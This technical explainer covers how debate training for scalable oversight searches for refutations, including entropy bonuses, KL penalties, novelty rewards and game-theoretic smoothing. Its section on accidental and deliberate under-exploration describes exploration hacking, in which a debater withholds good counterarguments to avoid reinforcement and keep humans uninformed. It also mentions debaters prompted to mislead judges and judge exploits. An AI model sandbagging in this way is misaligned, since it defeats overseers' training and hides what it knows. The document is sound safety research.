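# Techniques for broadening the search for refutations in debate training

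## How debate training searches for refutations and how it misses them

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers a human supervisor cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Reinforcement learning then trains each debater to win, by scoring its outputs and shifting it towards the ones that scored well. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise models that outperform their supervisors.

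Debate training depends on the opposing debater to find errors. A supervisor who would never have spotted an error in a long proof may well recognise it once someone points to the line. But the opposing debater has to produce that criticism during training, and nothing in the basic method ensures that it does. Researchers have proposed or borrowed several ways to broaden the search for criticisms: bonuses for varied outputs, rewards for new critiques, archives of different kinds of critiques, populations of opponents, tree search over possible arguments, and critiques that people write.

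### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. In the game, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning. Training produces a model that gives good opening answers, so nobody needs to hold the debate afterwards.

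Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of every argument and counterargument, but the debate follows a single path through it, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather in February. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the best first move depends on the whole tree of continuations, yet one game between strong players is evidence about that move. The comparison holds only if the players are strong, because a game in which one side overlooks the winning reply is misleading.

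In "AI safety via debate", Irving et al. base their argument for honesty on a central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by being the only one to switch), and that training can find something close to such an equilibrium.

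Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a version with unequal roles, which is the easier one to analyse. A proposer answers a question. A critic sees the answer and earns its reward when the judge rejects it. If a fraction r of the judge's votes accept the answer, the proposer receives r and the critic receives 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Irving and colleagues write a two-move game of this sort as a logical formula:

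∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is the answer, y is the critique, and H is the judge, which outputs 1 when it accepts the answer. The proposer has a winning answer if there is some x that the judge accepts whatever y the critic gives. A false answer has at least one refutation, a critique that correctly shows why the answer is false. Under optimal play the critic finds a refutation, so the false answer loses.

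*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later made a theoretical case for debate when the debaters have limited computing power. It defines a game in which one debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the other's is one minus that probability. If a debate protocol with the right properties exists, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff, even when its strategy is limited to a stated amount of computation. The paper offers this as a justification for training by self-play, in which a model debates itself or a copy of itself.

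The guarantee that honesty wins at equilibrium means that a winning strategy exists, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that debaters in training may be unable to find it. In the paper's model, debaters do not know the judge's rule in advance and see only the judge's verdicts. In some instances, opposed debaters cannot learn the truth, while cooperating debaters learn it after a constant number of mistakes. These instances are mathematical constructions, and the paper does not show how often language models meet them. The result does rule out any general argument that training arrives at honesty because honesty wins at equilibrium.

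### What a policy gradient reinforces

A debater's policy is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible output. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the critic responds to answer x with critique y. The policy-gradient method samples critiques from this distribution, collects the judge's rewards and changes the model's parameters θ after each sample by

Δθ = η (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

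where η is a small step size, R is the reward the sampled critique earned and b is a baseline, typically the average reward of a group of samples. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. A critique that beats the baseline therefore becomes more likely, one that falls short becomes less likely, and one that matches it produces no change.

Kenton and colleagues use a proprietary algorithm, so the formula shows the general idea but not their exact method. They form the group by running a debate, picking one turn at random, keeping everything before it fixed, and sampling several independent responses for that turn. When the turn is the critic's, the model produces several critiques of the same answer, which training can compare.

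Suppose a proposer gives a false answer with a subtle error, and assume for simplicity that the judge rejects the answer if it reads the refutation and accepts it otherwise. The critic samples eight critiques, and none mentions the error. Each gets a reward of 0 and the baseline is 0, so the critic's update is zero. The proposer gets a reward of 1. If its attempts at that question average 0.6, the false answer's reward is 0.4 above the baseline, and the update makes that answer more probable.

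If one of the eight critiques is the refutation, the baseline becomes 0.125. The refutation is then 0.875 above the baseline and the other seven critiques are 0.125 below it, so training pushes the critic strongly toward the refutation. Training still rewards the lie, because it won seven of the eight debates. That changes only after the critic has learned to produce the refutation often.

Both effects depend on the hit rate, p, which is the probability that one sampled critique of a given false answer is a refutation. Under the same assumption about the judge, the false answer earns an average reward of 1 − p, while a true answer that no critique can defeat earns 1. The penalty for giving the false answer is therefore exactly p. If p is 0.001, a penalty that small is easily lost in the noise when the judge's votes vary between samples.

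Kenton and colleagues' baseline had no critic, which sets p to zero. The proposer's reward for its mathematical answers kept rising while the answers became less accurate. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reading-comprehension debates by comparing two speeches for the same side of the same question. Training of this kind can reinforce a refutation only if one of the two speeches contains it. They scored each speech by the judge's confidence at the end of the debate, estimated from individual rollouts (a rollout is one sampled run). The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after training. The researchers expected gains from more skilled debaters only as long as the ability to refute grows along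 with general skill in argument.

Refuting some lies can make a critic more likely to refute similar lies it has never refuted, because neural networks generalise. A critic that learns to check signs on one algebra problem, for example, will probably check them on others. This helps most with common types of error, and helps little when the refutation is unlike any the critic has won with before.

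### The arithmetic of a missed refutation

If the critic draws K critiques independently and each is a refutation with probability p, the chance that at least one is a refutation is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table uses K = 8 and K = 800 for one answer. Drawing 800 critiques is equivalent to a hundred rounds of eight on the same answer with p unchanged.

| Hit rate p | Chance in 8 samples | Chance in 800 samples | Samples for an even chance |
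|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 55% | 693 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.08% | about 693,000 |

If a debater has a one in a hundred chance of producing the refutation on each attempt, repeated sampling is enough to find it. At one in a thousand, the chance that training finds it is roughly even, and at one in a million, training will almost never find it.

Hit rates can be that low even when a lie is easy to refute in principle. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some bound, in which a critic that knows the primes can always refute a false total. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the critic names that half. The proposer splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains, which the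 judge tests for primality.

A debate over about a million numbers takes 20 halvings. If the critic instead picks halves at random and the proposer confines its lie to one half at every step, the critic reaches the false entry with probability 1/2^20, or roughly one in a million. The critic earns the same reward for nineteen correct choices followed by a wrong one as for twenty wrong ones, so it can't tell from the reward that it was close.

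The techniques can also be sorted by which term of the formula they affect. Some affect p. Training the critic on human-written critiques, or on answers in which researchers have planted known errors, raises this hit rate before self-play begins. Entropy bonuses reward the policy for spreading its probability more evenly over possible outputs, and are used here mainly to stop p from falling. Other techniques affect K. The simplest is to sample more critiques, but the compute needed grows in proportion, so going from 8 to 800 takes a hundred times as much. Tree search also spends extra compute on tries, but directs it towards partial arguments that look promising, so it changes p as well.

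Novelty rewards, archives and populations of opponents mainly increase the variety among a critic's attempts. Variety matters because a critic's chance of refuting a false answer differs from one answer to the next. Suppose two critics each refute 10% of false answers on average with a single attempt. The first always uses the same line of attack, which works every time on a tenth of the answers and never on the rest. The second has an independent 10% chance against every answer on each attempt. With eight attempts per answer, the first critic still refutes only 10% of the false answers, while the second refutes 57%.

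Ordinary training pushes critics towards the single-minded type. Probabilities sum to one, so when an update makes a winning critique more likely, the others become less likely, including refutations the critic has not yet sampled. Suppose a stock complaint about skipped steps starts at 20% of the critic's output and wins often, while the refutation of some unusual lie starts at 0.1%. If training raises the stock complaint to 60% and everything else shrinks in proportion, the refutation drops to 0.05%, and its chance of appearing in 800 samples falls from 55% to 33%. If the stock complaint reaches 90%, that chance falls below 10%. Researchers call the extreme form of this narrowing entropy collapse.

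Kenton and colleagues saw their critic come to rely mainly on two kinds of criticism, pointing out skipped steps or unjustified claims and quibbling over ambiguous wording in the problem. That fits the mechanism, but a critic could also narrow its criticisms because those were the best ones available against its proposer.

### Accidental and deliberate under-exploration

A critic can miss a refutation by chance, because one it would have used never comes up. Training can then settle at a point where small changes help neither debater, although a very different critique would win. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports similar failures in controlled experiments on prover–estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. The agents converged on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or on equilibria in which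 the exchange carried no information. Guan and Hou conclude that a protocol's incentives at equilibrium do not reliably produce equilibria that gradient-based training can learn. Narrow search could cause such failures, but so could a weak estimator.

A model might also withhold the refutation on purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as exploration hacking, in which a model fails to explore strategies that would earn high reward in order to avoid having training reinforce them. The paper's example is a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments because it does not want humans to know about them. In self-play, one model often plays both roles, so a critique it withholds as critic is one it will not have to face as proposer. Buhl and colleagues separately list the possibility that training stops in a local minimum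 by accident. They guess that exploration hacking is the main danger, but call this "mostly a hunch".

Debates in which nobody mentions the error look the same whether the model misses the critique by accident or avoids it deliberately. If the miss is accidental, drawing more samples helps at the rate the formula gives. A model that avoids the critique deliberately can keep the critique's probability near zero however many samples researchers draw, and it can still collect an entropy bonus by varying its critiques in harmless ways. Planting errors with known refutations would expose clumsy avoidance, but perhaps not a model that recognises the planted errors.

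Kenton and colleagues ran a limited test of whether reward can overcome an intention to mislead. They prompted the proposer to give wrong answers, and in some runs prompted the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Training brought the proposer's accuracy back to about the usual peak, but the critic, facing a weakened judge, kept inventing arithmetic errors despite training. They describe prompted misalignment as a relatively mild stress test. One reason to agree is that a prompted model still occasionally gives an honest answer, which training can reinforce. A model that strategically avoids a behaviour gives training no examples of it to reinforce.

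### What an exploration guarantee would have to show

Buhl and colleagues wrote a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular use, for an AI research agent working inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent sabotages research, for instance by reporting false results. One of the main claims is that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could earn substantially more with a different policy. Evidence that training has levelled off supports only the weaker claim of a local equilibrium, so the safety case also needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models are not forgoing high reward from strategies they have not explored.

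Nobody yet knows how to obtain one, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap in their argument. Their early ideas are of several kinds:

- Estimate how much reward further exploration would bring, either with a model trained to predict it or by sampling many outputs from a trusted model and keeping the best, which gives a lower bound on what the debater should have found.
- Look inside the network, using interpretability methods to judge whether training converged because it reached equilibrium, or small perturbations to reveal training data that would change the reward unusually strongly.
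- Build models that explore too little on purpose and check which countermeasures work on them.
- Freeze the proposer and keep training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back.

They strongly expect that new white-box techniques, which examine a model's internals, will be necessary. The frozen-proposer test shows why examining behaviour alone may not be enough. If the critic shares the proposer's blind spot, or its tendency to avoid a subject, the proposer's reward stays high even when its answer can be refuted.

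Raising the hit rate improves training but does not supply this evidence. If 800 critiques of an answer contain no refutation, the hit rate could still be nearly 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the result cannot distinguish a true answer from a false one whose refutation is rarer than that. The proposer also adapts. Suppose researchers raise the critic's hit rate to 10% on 99 of 100 kinds of falsehood and leave the last at one in a million. The average hit rate is then about 9.9%, but training penalises every kind of falsehood except the last, so the falsehoods that remain will tend to be of that kind. A hit rate measured on a fixed set of errors will therefore overstate the protection against a proposer that can choose its errors.

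Some false arguments also contain a flaw that neither debater can locate with feasible computation. Debate researchers call these obfuscated arguments. A critic of any realistic size has effectively no chance of finding the flaw, even with broader sampling. Buhl and colleagues seek a debate protocol under which such arguments lose even when nobody finds the flaw.

All of this assumes that the judge rewards the right things. Buhl and colleagues say that if the reward is bad, more exploration does not necessarily lead to better outcomes. A critic that searches more widely will also find more judge exploits, which are arguments that win the verdict without being correct. A policy gradient reinforces these as readily as it reinforces refutations.

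## Entropy bonuses and other ways to keep critiques varied

The easiest way to keep a critic's output from narrowing is to change the objective rather than the sampling. The critic can earn extra reward for varied output or lose reward for drifting from its starting point. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) traces the idea to work by Williams and Peng in 1991.

### The entropy bonus and its optimum

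The entropy of a policy π over possible critiques y is H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y). It is zero when the critic always gives the same critique, and log N when it chooses evenly among N critiques. An entropy bonus adds this quantity to the expected reward:

J(π) = E[R(y)] + α H(π)

The coefficient α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Moving a little probability onto critique y changes J by R(y) − α log π(y), apart from a constant that is the same for every critique. At the optimum this quantity must be equal for all critiques, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would raise J. Solving for π gives

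π*(y) = exp(R(y)/α) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If a refutation earns 1 and every other critique earns 0, the refutation is exp(1/α) times as likely as any other single critique. That is about 22,000 times at α = 0.1 and 2.7 times at α = 1. No critique ever drops to zero probability.

This works for a game with a few dozen moves. But language models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a critique of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^1000 forms, almost all of them gibberish. An advantage of 22,000 to one is far too small to make up for this, so at α = 0.1 the optimal critic produces nonsense nearly all the time.

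### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Language-model training therefore often uses a different term, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. According to Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, the penalty stops a model from degenerating into gibberish to exploit flaws in the reward. The same reasoning as before gives the optimum:

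π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

An entropy bonus is a special case of a KL penalty, with a reference policy that is uniform over all strings. If the reference is a language model instead, gibberish starts with almost no probability and the penalty keeps it there.

Suppose the reference model produces the refutation of some false answer once in a million critiques, and its reward is 1 higher than that of any other critique. At β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) multiplies the refutation's relative weight by about 22,000, so the optimal critic produces it about 2% of the time, a share that depends steeply on β.

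| Coefficient β | Share of the refutation at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

The formula gives more weight to critiques that the reference model is likely to produce, as well as to those that succeed. If the example includes a judge exploit that also earns 1 and that the reference model produces once in a thousand critiques, then at β = 0.1 the exploit makes up about 96% of the critic's output and the refutation about 0.1%. A penalty of this kind protects against incoherent exploits but not fluent ones, which it favours over an unusual refutation.

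### Why training may not reach the optimum

Both formulas describe where the objective is highest, as if the judge had scored every possible critique. In actual training, the refutation's reward has no effect until the critic samples it, which will almost never happen at a probability of one in a million.

The entropy and KL terms affect even critiques that the critic has not sampled, because training can compute them from the model's probabilities without a verdict from the judge. But neither term favors a refutation over any other rare string. The KL penalty pulls the refutation back towards its reference probability, which is one in a million. An entropy bonus raises the probability of all unlikely outputs together, and doubling the probability of every rare critique would bring the refutation only to two in a million. Sampling the refutation once may not be enough either, since an update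 that made it ten times as likely would still leave its probability at one in 100,000.

These terms can more plausibly stop the hit rate from falling, but doing so involves a trade-off. Suppose a stock complaint makes up 20% of the reference model's critiques and earns 0.2 more than the rest. At β = 0.1, the optimal critic uses it 65% of the time, and the probability of every critique that training has not yet found to win falls to 44% of its original value. At β = 0.5, the critic uses the stock complaint only 27% of the time, and the other critiques keep 91% of their original probability. But at this higher β, a refutation that starts with a probability of one in a million can never rise above about seven in a million, even after the critic finds it.

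### Varied wording and varied arguments

A critic can raise its entropy by rewording the same objection. A critic that makes one objection in 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A critic that makes ten different, equally likely objections, each in a single wording, has an entropy of log 10, or 2.3 nats. The first critic gets an entropy bonus three times as large, although it can refute only the answers that its one objection fits.

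Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, express the distinction with the chain rule for entropy. If Z is the strategy behind an output Y, then

H(Y) = H(Z) + E[H(Y | Z)]

The entropy of a model's output, H(Y), is the sum of H(Z), the variety among strategies, and H(Y|Z), the variety in how the model words each one. This decomposition has been applied to correct solutions of maths problems, but it holds equally for critiques, where Z is the objection. A debate trainer wants H(Z) to be high, but a bonus on H(Y) rewards both terms equally. Rewarding distinct arguments directly is a separate technique, with its own difficulties.

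A model can also earn the entropy bonus by becoming incoherent. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a plain entropy bonus at a coefficient of 0.005. By step 40 its entropy had exploded. The probabilities for the first token of an answer, once concentrated on a few sensible words, were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, and its solutions had become largely meaningless tokens.

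Jiang and colleagues saw no such explosion at a coefficient of 0.001, and they attribute the explosion at 0.005 partly to the size of the vocabulary. A fluent model puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens, so it can raise its entropy far more by spreading probability over the many meaningless tokens than by varying its choice among the sensible ones. An even choice among 100,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.5 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for ten tokens.

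Long outputs make this worse, because one bad token disrupts the text after it. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, more than 99% of 500-token critiques contain at least one nonsense token.

### Entropy collapse in language-model training

The best evidence on how fast policies narrow comes from reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, where a program checks the answer and there is no opponent. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without an entropy term. Over runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, about 94% of the fall in entropy had happened, and accuracy rose little after that.

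Accuracy R and average token entropy H followed a simple curve in their runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy stops at b − a. Cui and colleagues used data from the first 15% of training to predict the final accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models to within about 0.5 percentage points on maths and 1.9 on code.

This close fit does not show that the loss of entropy causes the plateau. Both quantities change steadily as a model learns, and a model would be expected to become more certain as it gets better at a task. Cui and colleagues caution that other groups have seen different entropy patterns. They also found no relationship between accuracy and the entropy levels their interventions produced, which counts against trying to maximise entropy.

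Their account of the mechanism carries over to debate more directly. For a variant of the policy gradient called the natural policy gradient, they approximate the change in entropy after an update as

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(y), A(y))

where η is the step size and A(y) is the advantage, the amount by which y's reward beats the baseline. When outputs that are already likely also tend to win, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. A rare output that wins pushes entropy up. For a critic, each win by the stock complaint narrows the policy, and a win by an unusual refutation widens it. In their runs the covariance stayed positive throughout training.

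A tiny share of tokens accounts for most of the effect. At the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues designed two remedies based on this finding. Clip-Cov drops the updates for a random selection of high-covariance tokens. KL-Cov keeps those updates but adds a KL penalty that holds the probabilities of the highest-covariance tokens close to those under the policy that generated them.

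A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6% across seven maths benchmarks with ordinary training, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2%, respectively. The older methods did worse in the same study. Entropy bonuses with coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely changed entropy, 0.01 made it explode, and 0.005 held it steady without beating the other runs. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy also kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy.

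### Plain, selective and adaptive bonuses

Jiang and colleagues argued that an entropy bonus should apply only where the choice of token matters. Most tokens in a solution fill out a sentence, while a few, such as "To", "Once" or "Then", set the direction of the next step. Their method, SIREN, measures entropy only among the most probable tokens at each position, to avoid rewarding nonsense, and applies the bonus only at the positions where entropy is highest. It also replaces the goal of maximising entropy with a penalty for raising or lowering it from the model's initial level.

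They compared it with earlier methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging scores over five maths benchmarks. The majority-vote score is the share of problems on which the most common of several sampled answers was right.

| Training method | Majority vote | Average of single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 39.9% | 21.3% |
| No entropy term | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| Plain bonus, coefficient 0.001 | 49.2% | 44.5% |
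| Entropy added to the advantage | 46.4% | 43.5% |
| Updates on high-entropy tokens only | 49.8% | 43.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 48.2% | 43.0% |
| KL-Cov | 49.5% | 44.5% |
| SIREN | 54.6% | 46.1% |

Much of the improvement came from the two-sided penalty. Without it, the majority-vote score fell to 44.3%, and entropy climbed too high even at a coefficient of 0.0001. Using the penalty alone, without selecting tokens, gave a score of 52.3%.

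SIREN's 6.6-point lead under majority voting on each of two competition benchmarks, AIME 2024 and 2025, is only two questions out of 30. Majority voting is also the wrong measure for a critic, because it rewards a model whose samples agree, while a critic needs at least one good critique among many attempts. A better match is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. On pass@k at k = 256, SIREN led on AIME 2025 but did slightly worse than some of the alternatives on AIME 2024.

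Selecting which tokens get the bonus could still matter for rare refutations, because small probabilities multiply. Suppose the critic reaches a refutation only by taking an unusual turn at three points, each with a 1% chance. The hit rate is then one in a million. A bonus that kept each turn at 5% would raise the hit rate 125-fold, and the critic would need about 5,500 attempts instead of 693,000 for an even chance of sampling the refutation. Nobody has shown that a selective bonus does this for critiques. The example also assumes that the model is already uncertain at all three points, since SIREN ignores positions where the model is confident.

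Other researchers adjust the strength of the bonus during training. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* combines a reduced set of tokens with a coefficient that changes automatically. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues propose an adaptive coefficient because a fixed one is unstable across tasks and models.

Adjusting clipping limits also gives some control over entropy, without a bonus and with almost no overhead. Common algorithms use these limits to restrict how far a single update can move a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that clipping the updates for better-than-average outputs lowers entropy, while clipping those for worse-than-average outputs raises it.

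The methods' rankings are not very consistent across studies. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), which introduced the idea of adding entropy to the advantage, reported that this beat a plain entropy bonus, but in Jiang and colleagues' comparison it did worse than training with no entropy term. Clip-Cov improved results in Cui and colleagues' own tests but slightly worsened them in Jiang and colleagues' comparison.

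In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested how entropy relates to accuracy by training models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six objectives that affect entropy differently, using the same 8,000 problems and eight samples per problem. No ranking of the objectives by entropy matched their ranking by accuracy. One objective drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 61% and 71% on a standard maths test at the two sizes. The Clip-Cov objective had the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, its accuracy on that test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, and the model had almost stopped giving answers in the required format.

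Yu and colleagues found that token entropy was higher in failed solutions than in successful ones, so a run's entropy can look healthy because the model is still making many different mistakes. Among correct solutions, every trained model they could measure used a narrower range of strategies than the starting model. They ran each configuration only once, so one run's collapse is weak evidence of how often Clip-Cov fails. They also call the link between breadth of strategies and success over many samples exploratory.

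Two broader 2026 works support the same conclusion. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes strong results both with and without explicit entropy bonuses. *What Broke & Why*, a set of practical lessons, recommends Clip-Cov when exploration is fading but reports a run in which it only delayed a collapse. In another run, without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

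Debate might benefit more from varied output than these tasks do. A correct method for a maths problem stays correct, so a model loses little by settling on it. But a critic faces a proposer that learns to avoid the objections the critic makes well, so the critic may later need an objection that training has made very rare. None of the experiments in this group had such an opponent, so they don't test this.

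### Noisy best responses in debate

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approaches variety through game theory, treating debate as a repeated game in which each player chooses one of N possible sentences. It measures success by regret, the gap between what a player earned and what the best single sentence would have earned over the same rounds. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret low, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

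The theory gives each player an oracle, a procedure that returns the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. A player that always uses the exact best response is predictable. For example, a proposer might be able to hide an error in either the algebra or the citations, while the critic always checks wherever errors have been more common. A proposer that knows this rule can put the next error in the other place every time. Chen and colleagues cite a lower bound under which efficient algorithms with only an exact oracle can incur regret on the order of √N, which is impractically large when N is the number of possible sentences.

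A smoothed oracle adds random noise to each action's total payoff before choosing the best. When two actions have similar totals, the noise determines which is chosen, so the opponent can't predict the choice. With this oracle, regret over T rounds with N actions grows only as √(T ln N). For N = 2^1000, the average regret per round falls to roughly 0.1 after 70,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

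The method is closely related to an entropy bonus. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the smoothed oracle picks each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/scale), which is also the formula for the optimum of the entropy-regularised objective.

The theory assumes that an oracle can find refutations. Chen and colleagues count each call to the oracle as one unit of time, even though returning the best response among all sentences requires finding the refutation. Their guarantee is about how to choose among known critiques without becoming predictable.

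The debate experiment was a small proof of concept without training. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions, and only the debaters could see the passage. They argued for up to five rounds, and after each round the judge reported how likely it thought each answer was. In the control condition, every model always chose its most probable next token. The variants added noise to the probabilities shown to each debater, let the debaters sample their words at random, or did both.

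The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three variants than in the control, but only the combination differed significantly (one-tailed p = 0.045, not corrected for testing three variants). This is weak evidence that some randomness helps prompted debaters. It can't show whether randomness helps a critic learn refutations, because the experiment involved no training.

### How a bonus moves the equilibrium

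In the basic game, the two debaters' rewards always sum to 1. If training adds an entropy bonus with weight α to the critic's reward alone, the rewards sum to 1 + αH, where H is the entropy of the critic's policy. The game is no longer zero-sum, and the critic's best response now includes some critiques that are less likely to win, which helps a proposer who lies.

Suppose the critic can choose among 1,000 coherent critiques of a false answer, exactly one of which is a refutation. The judge rejects the false answer if it reads the refutation and accepts it otherwise, and it wrongly rejects a true answer one time in five, whatever the critic writes. Without an entropy bonus, the critic always gives the refutation, so the proposer earns 0 for the false answer and 0.8 for a true one. With a bonus coefficient of α = 0.2, the optimal critic gives the refutation only 13% of the time. The proposer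 then earns 0.87 for the false answer, so it does better by lying, even though the critic knows the refutation. This happens whenever α is above about 0.18.

Subtracting the critic's bonus from the proposer's reward would make the game constant-sum again, but the proposer would then get a higher reward for answers that provoke a narrow range of critiques, regardless of whether the answers are true. Giving both debaters a bonus would reward the proposer for varying its answers. Because a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, this would partly reward false answers.

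The usual fix is to shrink the coefficient during training. In the example, the critic gives the refutation 13% of the time at α = 0.2, 96% at 0.1 and practically always at 0.05. The equilibrium of the game with a bonus approaches that of the original game as α approaches zero. In Chen and colleagues' smoothed oracle, the coefficient shrinks automatically because the noise stays the same size while the total payoffs grow every round. However, their guarantee applies to the average of all the strategies played, while debate training normally keeps only the final model.

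Choosing the schedule is harder. If the coefficient falls before the critic has sampled the refutation, the critic settles on the critiques it already makes, and the refutation becomes even less likely. Trainers cannot directly tell when it is safe to lower the coefficient, because a refutation that the critic has never sampled leaves no sign that it is missing. The proposer also keeps changing, and may settle on a new kind of falsehood once the bonus is gone.

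### Costs

These methods use little extra compute. The model already calculates the token probabilities that entropy depends on, and Cui and colleagues' remedies change only a few lines of the training code. But responses grew steadily longer when they trained with these remedies, and a longer critique takes more compute to write and more of the judge's time to read.

Tuning the coefficient is the larger burden. A value of 0.005 held entropy steady in Cui and colleagues' runs but destroyed the model in Jiang and colleagues' runs, where 0.001 had little effect on entropy. A trainer who copies a published coefficient may therefore get stable entropy or a ruined model. In debate, the judge and opponent also change the size of the rewards as training proceeds.

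The bonus also directly reduces reward while it is applied. If the critic's optimum is to give a known refutation 2% of the time, a false answer goes unpunished in 98% of debates. In ordinary training, lost reward means somewhat lower accuracy, but in debate training it also weakens the proposer's incentive to be honest.

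## Rewards for new and different critiques

An entropy bonus rewards a critic as much for rewording an objection as for finding a new one. A novelty bonus compares the critiques themselves and gives extra reward to those that differ from the rest. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic's reward levelled off fairly early in training, which a shortage of new objections could explain. However, the experiments with novelty bonuses used language models that write or solve maths problems without an opponent, so their relevance to debate is partly inferred.

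In debate training, the method would have the critic write several critiques of the same answer and the judge score each one. A separate procedure would then measure how much each critique differs from the others in the group, or from stored earlier ones. Training would combine the two scores into one reward and update the critic with the usual policy gradient.

### Measuring how new a critique is

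Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of one false answer. Six reword the complaint that the argument skips a step, one refutes the answer, and one makes an irrelevant remark about the history of the problem.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. A text's novelty is the share of the other texts in its group that the classifier labels as different. In a group of eight critiques made up of six rewordings of one point, a refutation and an irrelevant remark, each rewording differs from two of the seven others and scores 2/7, or 0.29. The refutation and the irrelevant remark both score 1.

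Another way uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, define the novelty of a response as

1 − max cos(z, z′)

where z is the response's embedding, z′ ranges over the embeddings in memory, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. Their memory holds the six most recent correct responses to the same problem, along with the other responses in the current group. On this measure the rewordings might score 0.1, the refutation 0.8 and the irrelevant remark 0.9.

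A third option is to count outcomes. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) count how often the model has given each final answer to a maths question, and add a bonus of 1/√N for an answer it has given N times. The bonus is 0.5 after four occurrences and 0.1 after a hundred. They also tried a penalty that doesn't use past counts, in which a response loses 1/n for each other response in its group of n that gives the same answer. If a program could match critiques the way it matches final answers, each of the six rewordings would lose 5/8.

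Counting works for maths because the starting models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over many samples. Critiques have no final answer to match. Trainers could make the critic name the step it objects to and count how often it names each step, but this would treat different objections to the same step as identical.

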